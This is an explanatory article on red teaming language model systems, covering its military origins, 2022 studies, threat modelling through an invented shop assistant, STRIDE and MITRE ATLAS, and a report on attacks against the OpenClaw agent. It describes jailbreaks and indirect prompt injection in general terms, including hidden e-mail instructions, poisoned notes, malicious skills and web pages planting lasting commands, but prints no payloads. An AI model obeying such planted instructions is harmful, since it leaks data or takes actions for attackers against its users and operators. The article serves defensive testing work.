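# Red teaming of language model systems and the attack surface catalogues that structure it

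## What red teaming is and what an attack surface catalogue is for

Red teaming is authorised adversarial testing in which people try to make a system fail or do harm, so that its makers can fix the fault before an attacker finds it or an ordinary user runs into it. Developers now red-team products built on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and which can therefore answer questions, write and follow instructions. The attack surface of such a product is every point where someone can influence it or get something out of it. An attack surface catalogue is a structured list of these points, the known attack techniques, the weaknesses behind them, the harms that can follow and the remedies. Testers can use it to search methodically and to report what they did not test.

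### From war games to computer security

The term "red teaming" comes from the military. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces represented its own forces and red pieces the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the use of red from this game to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States.

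The military has since extended the term well beyond playing the enemy. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) used it for any group that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions, including devil's advocates and independent advisers. Members of the Board's task force remarked that they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they had served on red teams. The British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) also uses the broad sense. Computer security uses a narrower one. The US standards institute NIST, as paraphrased by the broadcaster WTOP (2026), defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate adversarial attacks on an organisation's systems.

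The practice is older than the National Security Agency teams of the 1980s, which Majumdar and colleagues credit as the first. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted stronger security in Multics, a time-sharing operating system for many simultaneous users, but its manufacturer, Honeywell, declined the work because it considered Multics secure enough already. Two Air Force officers attacked the system to produce evidence that it was not, and *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) reports the flaws they found. According to *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), they also hid a trap door (a concealed way in) on the development system at MIT and then verified that Honeywell had shipped it to the Pentagon. Nobody found the trap door until about a year after the report was published, although the report contained a hint about it.

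### Two experiments of 2022

Language models became part of this tradition late. Two papers from 2022 show the forms the work took, in which either models or people attacked a language model.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A second model wrote half a million questions to open a conversation, and the chatbot answered them. A classifier trained to recognise offensive language flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%. With other prompts, the same method found that the chatbot gave out real telephone numbers as its own.

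Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to write questions that drew offensive answers. At the most aggressive setting, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Its success rate had risen more than tenfold, but it kept repeating one pattern that worked and so tried a much narrower range of questions. A high success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that testers have examined much of a system. Perez and colleagues present the method as a complement to manual testing, partly because a flawed classifier can miss whole kinds of failure.

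For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic asked 324 US crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, then at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The 38,961 attacks covered models of three sizes, each with four levels of safety treatment. One treatment was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce replies that score well on a measure derived from people's choices. Larger models trained this way were harder to attack, at least by the harm score that another model assigned to the conversations. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

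People also did not agree much with each other. When reviewers re-judged a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the question to yes or no raised it to 0.49.

### The parts of a system, and a shop that runs one

Both experiments tested little more than a model and a chat window. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, describes a shift after 2022 towards applications that connect a model to tools, databases and outside sources. A language model system in this sense combines a model with an interface, operator instructions that set the model's role and limits, and filters that screen inputs and outputs. It may also have documents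 to consult, tools, and a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. If the tools let the system take actions as well as write text, it is an agent.

An invented online shop has a support assistant that chats with customers on the website and reads the e-mails they send. It consults the shop's help articles, keeps notes on customers and looks up orders. It can also pay refunds of up to 200 euros, but only in chat. Even in this modest product, text reaches the model from the chat, e-mails, help articles, order records and its own old notes, and some of that text comes from people the shop has no reason to trust. A trust boundary is a place where content from a less trusted source passes into a more trusted part of the system, such as from a stranger's e-mail into the customer notes.

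A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's assistant to write abuse about a neighbour. Prompt injection is text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives in outside content, such as an e-mail or a web page. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a user's e-mails. A scammer sends an e-mail with a hidden instruction, and the assistant obeys it and shows the user a malicious link, which the user clicks while using the assistant normally.

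The underlying weakness is that language models often struggle to distinguish their operator's instructions from the material they are working on. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that one must assume a model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information in its context. A 200-euro limit in the assistant's instructions therefore gives the shop little protection. If the payment software enforces the limit, it holds regardless of what the model writes.

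Some failures happen without an attacker. A user with no hostile intent may ask an ordinary question about a faulty heater and get dangerous advice. Microsoft's team plays such users as well as hostile ones, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful text is probably worse when someone triggers it by accident.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark tests every model with the same questions and scoring, so the results are comparable. The shop might use one to choose between two models, but it could not learn whether its own refund tool is safe, because no public test includes that tool. Benchmarks also measure harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes far more human effort, in the experience of Bullwinkel and colleagues, but it can uncover new kinds of harm, which new benchmarks may then cover.

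A penetration test is a search for conventional software flaws, such as one that lets a customer open someone else's order by changing a number in the web address. That flaw doesn't involve a language model. In practice, penetration testing and AI red teaming overlap, because an AI red team that ignored conventional flaws would miss easy ways in. Microsoft's team, for example, used an outdated component and a crafted file to reach the internal resources of a video-processing AI application. The Cyber Scheme's *Red Team Definition*, a British attempt at standard wording, attributes some of the confusion between penetration testing and red teaming to clients who believe red teaming is simply better and so order the wrong service.

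An audit checks a system against stated requirements. Multics was also audited, and in 1985 a strengthened version received a Class B2 rating under the US government's published criteria for trusted computer systems. A red team can't give such a rating, because an attack exercise yields only a list of things that went wrong under certain conditions, and an empty list may only mean that the attackers ran short of time or ideas. Honeywell had blurred this difference years before the rating. According to Karger and Schell, it issued a press release claiming that the Air Force had found some problems, that all of them were fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" the security of Multics. The problems were real, but the other two claims were false.

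### Four documents that people confuse

Testers work with several kinds of list, and the word "catalogue" gets attached to most of them.

| Document | What it contains | What it might hold for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| List of harms | Outcomes to prevent, whatever causes them | One customer's address reaches another customer |
| Catalogue of techniques | General methods of attack, without the steps | Indirect prompt injection through e-mail |
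| Benchmark | Fixed test cases and a scoring rule | A set of customer questions, with a rule for which answers count as failures |
| Library of payloads | The exact texts, files or code that make attacks work | The full wording of an e-mail that once succeeded |

The work described above includes examples of all four. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers label conversations with 20 topic tags, such as hate speech or self-harm. These tags form a list of harms, but they don't record how an attacker elicited them. MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attack methods against AI systems, is a catalogue of techniques. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention DecodingTrust and Toxigen as benchmarks, and their automated testing software, PyRIT, includes sets of ready-made prompts that serve as a library of payloads.

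Confusing them leads to wrong conclusions. If the shop runs every prompt in a library and all of them fail, it has learned only that those prompts fail against this version of its assistant. The technique they share may still work when worded differently.

An attack surface catalogue links the list of harms to the catalogue of techniques and adds the entry point, weakness and remedy for each link. Testers need both lists, because someone who knows only that addresses must not leak doesn't know where to begin, and someone who has only a list of forty techniques has no reason to try one before another. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harms that could really occur and working backwards to the paths an adversary could take.

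### What a catalogue adds, and what it risks

Ganguli and colleagues gave their workers loose instructions to encourage creativity. Although the models had learned partly from Python code, the researchers saw no requests for a harmful program among almost 39,000 attacks. Anthropic staff, probing informally, also found a class of successful role-play attacks that the released data did not contain. More attempts of the same kind probably would not have closed such gaps, because about 50 of the workers had produced some 80% of the attacks. Unguided probing leaves no record of the attacks nobody thought to try. A catalogue with an empty row for harmful code would have shown that gap, and someone would have had to decide whether to fill it, though this would not have guaranteed better attacks.

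A catalogue also gives testers shared names for weaknesses. One tester at the shop may write that the assistant "went strange after an e-mail", while another writes that it followed a hidden command in a message. Unless both file the finding as indirect prompt injection, nobody will see that they found the same weakness, and the engineers may repair it in only one place. Microsoft's team maps its techniques to public catalogues whenever it can.

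Another early example from Multics is *Multics Security Holes List, Revision 6* (Saltzer and Hunt, 1974), which gave each known hole a description, a suggested remedy, a current status and a category by consequence (disclosure of information, modification of it, or denial of service). The status notes are the most instructive part because several record that a fix covers the common accidents but a determined attacker could still exploit the underlying fault, which is easy to forget once someone has marked a problem as dealt with.

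The same list shows how a catalogue can narrow its readers' view. In his covering letter, Saltzer wrote that none of the holes found so far was a fundamental design error, and that all were simple slips programmers could correct one by one. A few months later, Karger and Schell concluded that Multics needed restructuring before anyone used it in an open environment. The two judgements do not strictly conflict, since Saltzer was describing reported holes and Karger and Schell had professional attackers in mind. Still, a list of separate holes with separate remedies makes it easier to believe that the underlying design is sound, and Karger and Schell's own trap door could not have appeared on any list of known faults. Reviewers for Ganguli and colleagues found a similar limit. They used the tag "Other" so often that a fixed set of labels seemed unlikely ever to be complete. Ganguli and colleagues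 suggest combining a taxonomy with free exploration, which seems right because testers also need time to look for problems nobody has listed yet.

Attackers can read a catalogue too. Saltzer had each copy of the Multics list labelled with its recipient's name and asked that it not be reproduced, though he also insisted that legitimate users should have access to it. Ganguli and colleagues decided to publish their attack data, which could help others build safer models or train more harmful ones. How much a document reveals to attackers depends a good deal on which of the four kinds it is. A fraudster would learn little from reading that strangers might plant instructions in e-mails to the shop, but would learn more from the exact e-mail that worked last Tuesday.

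## Listing the ways into a system and the harms it could do

Published catalogues describe attacks on systems in general. Before using one, a red team has to describe the particular system it will test by listing its entry points and impacts. Entry points are the channels through which outside content reaches the model, and impacts are the harms that could follow. Security engineers call this work threat modelling, and did it for ordinary software long before language models.

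### Following the text through the system

The usual first step is to draw a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists the four kinds of element in such a diagram: external entities, processes, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. In the shop's diagram, customers are external entities, the assistant and the payment software are processes, and the help articles, order records and customer notes are data stores. The data flows are arrows showing which way the text moves.

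The diagram has to match the running system. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns against working from simplified design documents, and it treats the assembly of the prompt (the complete text the model receives) as a security boundary. Each time a customer writes, the shop's software combines the operator's instructions, the customer's message, a help article or two and the stored notes into one text. A design document might show all this as a single arrow from customer to assistant. Some entry points, such as model updates, never appear in a conversation. Microsoft (2026) lists model updates as entry points along with prompts, plugins, retrieved data, memory and connections to outside software.

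Next, the team marks each trust boundary and asks, for every channel that crosses one, who can write to it and what the model can do after reading it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, takes this approach and records for each threat the boundary, the data an attacker controls, the privileged operation that follows and the component in between. It also splits tampering into two categories, because an attacker's data can cross one boundary where the software builds the prompt and another where it calls tools or loads new skills, and fixing the first would leave the second open.

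The shop's answers, all invented, look like this:

| Channel | Who can write to it | What the model can do after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Anyone who visits the website | Look up orders, write notes, pay refunds |
| E-mails | Anyone who knows the address | Look up orders, write notes, send a reply |
| Help articles | Shop staff and two suppliers | Whatever the current chat or e-mail allows |
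| Stored notes | The assistant, using what customers told it | Whatever the current chat or e-mail allows |

Order records have no row because the shop's software passes on only dates, products and amounts. They would need one if it also passed on the remarks that customers type for the delivery driver.

The stored notes contain information from customers, but they are easy to mistake for internal data because the assistant writes them. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare assistant into eight trust zones and treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path. It assumes that flows within a zone are secure, which keeps the analysis manageable. But if the shop put the assistant and its notes in one zone, nobody would examine what the notes contain, and a stranger's claim in Monday's e-mail could reach the model on Friday as the shop's own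 record. It is safer to judge a text by who first wrote it than by where it is stored.

Who can write also affects how serious a threat is. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language model systems, scores "token wasting", an attack that uses up the text-processing a system's operator pays for. In one scenario, the score rises simply because the attacker no longer needs high privileges, or any at all.

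### What STRIDE covers and what it leaves out

Once they have drawn the diagram, many teams check it against STRIDE, a list of six classes of security threat whose initials form the name. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security firm Bishop Fox, credits Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg with developing it at Microsoft in the 1990s. Certain classes apply to certain elements of the diagram. For a data store, for example, teams ask whether its contents could leak.

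| Class | The question it asks | An example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone pose as another person or program? | A stranger writes in as a customer whose order number they found |
| Tampering | Can someone alter data or code? | A false claim ends up in the customer notes |
| Repudiation | Can someone deny an action because no record proves it? | No log shows which text led the assistant to pay a refund |
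| Information disclosure | Can someone see what they should not? | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Can someone exhaust the system or block it for others? | Endless long requests use up the month's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Can someone do what their role forbids? | A customer obtains a refund that only staff should approve |

All six STRIDE classes carry over to language models in some form, though people disagree about which attacks belong in which class. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) extends tampering to the contamination of training data and counts jailbreaking as elevation of privilege. The table in Sophos' *Unravelling the Attack Surface of AI Systems* puts prompt injection under spoofing and tampering, while the accompanying text links it to spoofing and information disclosure. The disagreement is understandable, since one injected instruction could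 cause a leak, a false note or a refund, depending on which tools the model has. It does little harm when a team uses STRIDE to prompt questions, but it means that two teams' counts of findings per class may not be comparable.

Bishop Fox attributes the difficulty to components no longer having fixed roles. The shop's diagram shows the assistant as a process, but when the assistant calls the payment software, it acts like an employee with permission to spend money.

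A larger gap in STRIDE is that it has no class for bad advice. Suppose a customer asks how to restart a heater and the assistant describes a method that could start a fire. Nobody has posed as someone else, altered data or exceeded their role, so a team that relied on STRIDE alone would probably leave such advice off its list.

### Starting from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harms, and they suggest two considerations for working out which harms are realistic. The first is what the system can do. Larger models can often read text in base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, so an attacker could hide an instruction in it. A smaller model may be unable to read it at all, in which case testing for this attack would probably waste time. When the Microsoft team tested the Phi-3 family of models, the larger ones were generally better at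 following users' instructions, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may also make them easier to jailbreak.

The second consideration is where people use the system. The same model might help a novelist with a plot or summarise patient records for a clinic, and the same mistake would do far more damage in the clinic.

Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling begins one step earlier, with a list of things worth protecting, which includes users' safety, their trust in the answers, private data, and the integrity of the instructions and of the agent's actions. Microsoft says, without giving figures, that teams often give too little protection to abstract assets such as trust and correctness, and that failures there do the most lasting damage. Microsoft also advises teams to decide early which actions a system should never take, whatever the benefit. The shop might decide that the assistant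 must never tell one customer another's address.

The team then works backwards from each harm. For a wrongly paid refund, the shop asks which text can reach the model while the refund tool is available. This includes chat messages and any help article or stored note the assistant reads during a chat.

### Failures that need no attacker

Many of these harms can affect people who use the system more or less as its makers intended. Microsoft describes users who treat a model's answer as an expert's judgement, apply it in a setting it does not suit, or accept a wrong answer because the design makes errors hard to spot.

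Bullwinkel and colleagues report two tests of this kind. In the first, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, someone seeking mental health advice and someone who expressed an intention to self-harm. The published account doesn't give the number of conversations or the share that went badly, so it illustrates a method but can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot failed. The team also had to decide what counted as a bad reply, and was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to draft guidelines that give testers a scenario, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and the possible harms by severity.

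The second test looked for gender bias in an image generator. The testers wrote prompts that left people's gender open, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. A single picture of a male boss and a female secretary is unobjectionable, so the testers needed many images to reveal the harm. Fifty images are enough to show a strong bias but not a weak one. If each boss were equally likely to be male or female, about 97% of 50-image sets would contain between 18 and 32 female bosses. A count of 20 would be weak evidence of bias, while a count of 3 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four sample images but no totals, so the size of the bias is unknown.

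They also explain why such harms are harder to assess than conventional security flaws, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and rate. After seeing one harmful reply, a tester still doesn't know how often it would recur or why the model produced it, and other people may not agree that it was harmful.

Ordinary use can also leak data. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly gave agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work. According to a summary published with Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, agents sometimes mishandled data even when they completed the task correctly. A test that checks only the final result would miss this.

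### Who decides what counts as harm

Microsoft's red team works out its categories of harmful content with the company's Office of Responsible AI, which applies an internal standard. Policy staff can keep such categories consistent and in line with the law, but they may be unable to tell whether a particular answer about heaters is dangerous. For specialised subjects such as medicine, Bullwinkel and colleagues relied on domain experts. A third group, the people whom a system might hurt, know what would insult or endanger them.

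In practice, many definitions come from none of these groups. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had created their own collections of adversarial prompts and ten who had reused existing ones. They searched public repositories for such collections, found 107 suitable candidates and invited 76 of them, favouring those whose work had the most downloads and citations. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

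People who reused a collection mostly adopted its definition of harm. One participant sampled from a set with 14 harm categories, so only harms in those categories could count in the new work. Another gave most space to illegal suggestions and little to fake news about celebrities, which he considered less severe. People who built their own collections also chose what to include. One team asked people about social stigmas and read the literature, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

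Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single questions and answers, so they did not test for harms that build up over a conversation. The researchers often found that nobody had asked whom a risk would affect. None of the 22 reported working with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming. One did remark, however, that a machine can't reliably judge instructions for making poison gas and that the field could learn from the humanities and social sciences.

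All the participants had a background in computer science, 15 were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so teams that test commercial products may well work differently. The interviews show how a category can pass from one collection to the next without anyone reconsidering it. A shop that downloads a ready-made list of harms would also be adopting categories without reconsidering them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend building scenarios around specific communities and defining risks with domain experts, though the interviews can't show that wider consultation would uncover more harms.

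The participants also differed over when to choose the categories. One chose 22 categories before testing began. Another collected real conversations in which users had tried to get round a chatbot's limits, then sorted them into six types. Sorting afterwards can reveal harms nobody expected, but it depends more on the sorter's judgement. A shop could do both by starting from a short list and reading a sample of real complaints.

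### Borrowed points of view

If the right people aren't available, a model can partly imitate them. Many automated methods take a set of harmful requests and rewrite them by category of risk and style of attack. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added a persona, a short description of the person supposedly asking. Some personas were red-teaming experts and others were ordinary users. The researchers wrote four by hand and had a model generate the rest to suit each request. They started with up to 150 harmful requests from a public benchmark and attacked six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, all since overtaken by newer models.

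| Persona used for the rewriting | Attack success rate | Variety of wording (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One fixed expert, a "historical revisionist" | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Experts generated to suit each request | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users generated to suit each request | 16.0% | 0.670 |
| One fixed ordinary user, a yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |

Attacks using the fixed expert persona succeeded most often, but their wording was slightly less varied than that of attacks without personas. Attacks using generated expert personas were both more successful and more varied than those without personas. The variety score measures only how few words the prompts share, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the attacks found different kinds of harm. GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and judged them.

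The "ordinary users" here had ordinary biographies, but their requests were harmful from the start. In one successful prompt, a stay-at-home mother asked for arguments for keeping a gun despite legal restrictions. Such a test can show whether a model still refuses the same request when a different sort of person makes it, but it can't replace testing with innocent questions, such as a customer's question about a heater.

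Deng and colleagues then gave 11 industry practitioners a tool for writing their own personas. All but one wrote about themselves at some point, and they were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when they wrote as "I" than when they invented a character. Participants who edited the generated prompts more tended to have more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer (−0.68). The researchers treat these figures as hypotheses for later work because there were so few participants and everyone tried the methods in the same order.

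One participant thought that most of the generated prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. Deng and colleagues also worry that personas can turn into caricatures, and recommend describing a person's circumstances instead of a group's supposed traits. When the stakes are high, they want someone from the community to review the persona or help write it. A shop that can't yet ask its customers may reasonably use a persona as a first draft, but the customers will know things that the persona leaves out.

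### Testing in other languages

Public exercises have included some of the people that company teams lack. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes three of the largest, two American and one organised by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

The Singapore exercise, held in late 2024, looked for cultural stereotypes that language models produce in everyday use. More than 50 people from nine countries took part in person, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, and over 300 from seven countries took part online, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. They tested four models in English and in regional languages. In workshops beforehand, the organisers and red teamers identified the three main bias concerns for each country. These concerns differed between countries. In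 GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), IMDA staff said that race may matter more in Singapore, and religion or geography elsewhere. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* also recommends consulting local people on where to set the threshold for "harmful".

IMDA repeated the exercise in January 2026 with a different harm, data leakage from applications. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications in seven challenges. A participant working in English needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get the data from one application. When the same application ran in Khmer, one simple question was enough. A single comparison on one application is weak evidence of how large the difference usually is.

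Microsoft's team found more reassuring evidence when it tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over from English surprisingly well, although the later stages of training had used only English. This is compatible with the earlier result, because developers have far more Chinese or Spanish text to train on than Khmer. Bullwinkel and colleagues left open whether the pattern would hold for languages with less training text.

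Even a chatbot with a narrow purpose can give risky answers. A Thai bank used one only to explain insurance and other benefits to its employees. Testers tried it in Thai, romanised Thai, English and a mixture of Thai and English. An IMDA manager told GovInsider that, when asked in Thai about shares on the Thai stock exchange, the chatbot named specific securities in a way that could be taken for investment advice. A shop that sells abroad should therefore record the languages in which it has tested each risk, since a chatbot that passes a test in English may fail it in Thai.

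### Sixteen cells, three of them struck

The shop can now make a table with its entry points as rows and its impacts as columns. It chooses four of each, which gives 16 cells. Each case goes in the row for the channel whose text is leading the model to act when the harm happens. If a stranger's e-mail puts a false claim into the notes and the assistant later pays a refund because of that note, the case goes in the row for stored notes. The examples are invented, and several involve no attacker.

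| | Another customer's data disclosed | Refund wrongly paid | Unsafe advice | Runaway cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Someone talks the assistant into reading out another person's order | A customer claims that a delivered parcel never came | An ordinary question about a heater gets a dangerous answer | Someone keeps the assistant writing all night |
| E-mails | A hidden instruction makes the reply include a stranger's address | Struck: no refund tool in e-mail | A wrong safety answer goes out and nobody follows it up | The assistant and another firm's automatic replies answer each other for a weekend |
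| Help articles | An article uses a real customer's order as its example | An old article promises refunds that the shop no longer gives | An article for last year's heater gives the wrong steps for this year's | Struck: capped length |
| Stored notes | A note about one customer sits in another's file | A false note says that staff have already approved a refund | A note wrongly calls the customer an electrician, so the assistant leaves out the warnings | Struck: capped length |

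The team removes three cells, which leaves 13. It removes refunds by e-mail because the assistant has no refund tool when it handles e-mail. Like the 200-euro limit, this restriction is reliable only if the payment software enforces it.

The other two strikes rely on length limits for articles and notes, which reduce how much text the model has to process. A length limit is a weaker reason than a missing tool, because a short note could still lead the assistant to write an enormous reply or repeat the same lookup hundreds of times. The shop's software must therefore limit replies and lookups too. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* sets a useful precedent by listing each threat it excluded with a reason, so readers can check whether the reason still applies.

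The columns deserve the same scrutiny. Two of the shop's four impacts are losses to the shop itself, and none covers customers who get slower or ruder service because of the language they write in. If the shop asked such customers, it might well add a fifth column. The 13 cells in the current grid also differ in urgency, so the team will have to rank them before it starts testing.

Suppose that returns pile up in November and a manager switches on the refund tool for e-mail as well. Anyone who knows the shop's e-mail address can now try to get money from the assistant. The reason for striking refunds by e-mail no longer applies, so the grid is back to 14 cells. A team that retests only when the model changes would miss this, because the model, its instructions and the filters all stay the same. Less obviously, the shop could restore a second cell by raising the length limit on help articles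 to fit complete product manuals.

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* advises teams to document tool permissions together with data flows and trust boundaries. The shop could do this simply by writing beside each struck cell the setting it depends on, and beside that setting a reminder to reopen the cell before changing the setting.

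## The published catalogues and how each is made

The shop's grid pairs entry points with harms, but it doesn't show which attacks could connect them. A team can take those from public catalogues. Some record only attacks that someone has shown to work, while others include risks that a group of experts considers serious. Several have no category for failures that happen without an attacker. A team should find out who made a catalogue and what evidence they used before relying on it.

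### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* traces it to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others in 2020 and relaunched as ATLAS in 2021. ATLAS takes its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

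MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains four kinds of record. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A mitigation is a countermeasure, and a case study describes one attack as a sequence of techniques. Suppose a fraudster learns that the shop's assistant keeps notes on customers, plants a false claim in them, and later uses it to get a refund. In ATLAS, these steps belong to the tactics Reconnaissance, Persistence and Impact. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, and the other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

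The entry for indirect prompt injection is typical. Its number, AML.T0051.001, marks it as a sub-technique of prompt injection. The entry gives a short description, the dates it was created and last changed, and the kinds of system the technique applies to, which are generative and agentic AI. It does not include steps for carrying out the attack.

Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system. "Realized" means that a hostile attacker has used it in a real incident. The scale has no level for attacks that nobody has yet made work, so a team that expects a completely new attack will have to write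 its own description.

MITRE rates direct prompt injection as Realized and indirect prompt injection as Demonstrated, but it rates the parent entry that covers both as Realized. A reader who checks only the parent entry might conclude that criminals already plant instructions in e-mails to assistants, which the rating for indirect injection doesn't support. The ratings also don't measure frequency, since a single incident is enough for Realized.

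Some ratings are hard to explain. The entry for phishing with deepfakes (synthetic voices or videos of real people) cites many fraud cases, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, yet MITRE rates it only Feasible. The reason may be that the fraudsters deceived people and Realized requires an incident that targets an AI system, although ordinary phishing also deceives people and is rated Realized. Two other entries describe almost the same act, obtaining the instructions an operator has given a model, but one is rated Feasible and the other Demonstrated. A team that ranks its tests by maturity should therefore read the entries as well as the labels. It may also have to search the case studies for evidence, because some entries, including the one for indirect prompt injection, list no references.

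### How ATLAS grows

In September 2025, MITRE counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in its ATLAS catalogue. The training organisation EC-Council has since reported 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies, while CyberDefenders counted about 101 techniques in the May 2026 version. EC-Council's technique count is probably higher because it includes sub-techniques. If so, the combined total of techniques and sub-techniques rose from 112 to 170 in about a year.

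Much of the growth of ATLAS came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE runs with member companies of its Center for Threat-Informed Defense. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, wrote that the project was meant to share incidents and new weaknesses quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported that by May 2026 it had helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project focused partly on attacks on agents. It also prepared code that imitates attacks, and MITRE plans to release this code.

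Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their contributions, including Microsoft, five banks and several security firms. Such organisations are good sources because they see many attacks. But relying on them means that ATLAS probably covers the problems of large companies better than those of small ones, and that an incident a company prefers to keep quiet may never become a case study.

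ATLAS used to change at irregular intervals. MITRE published three updates in 2024, with none between March and October. It now publishes one every month, which helps testers keep up but makes old reports harder to compare with new ones. In September 2025, for example, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". A finding filed under the old name alone could be hard to find later, so testers should record each entry's number and the ATLAS version they used.

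A recent date on an entry doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has reviewed its evidence. Entries as different as phishing, jailbreaks and model theft all have the same last-modified date, 27 May 2026, which suggests a single edit to the whole collection.

The largest omission in ATLAS is harm that occurs without an attacker, and it follows from the catalogue's purpose. All 16 tactics describe what an adversary is trying to do, and even the entry called "User Harm" is about victims of an attack. Like STRIDE, ATLAS therefore has no category for the dangerous answer about a heater, and it would help little with the shop's whole column for unsafe advice.

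Conventional software flaws are a smaller difficulty. ATLAS includes some of them, but ATT&CK covers them far more fully. The division between the two catalogues is changing, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes an October 2026 release of ATT&CK that adds techniques focused on AI.

### The rapid report on OpenClaw

Even a monthly release can be slow when people adopt a new product quickly. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks across its users' computers and accounts without constant supervision. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published a report on four cases involving OpenClaw, the most recent only six days old.

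In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. They could read login details for connected services and, through the chat, take full control of the agent's software container. In the second case, researchers hid an instruction in a "skill", an add-on that users share through a public registry, and showed that it could run code on a user's computer. They also exploited flaws in the registry to raise the skill's downloads above 4,000 within an hour, which made it look trustworthy.

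The other two cases began with web pages. In one, a single click on a malicious link was enough to take over the computer running OpenClaw. In the other, the security firm HiddenLayer showed that a page could plant lasting instructions in the agent, which then accepted further commands from a remote server.

MITRE mapped the four attacks onto ATLAS and found several recurring techniques: direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". That claim goes too far, because researchers carried out all four attacks. The attacks show what works against OpenClaw, and perhaps what researchers like to look for, but four such cases can't show what criminals rely on. MITRE also uses maturity as a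 proxy for real-world likelihood, although a technique can be mature and still rare.

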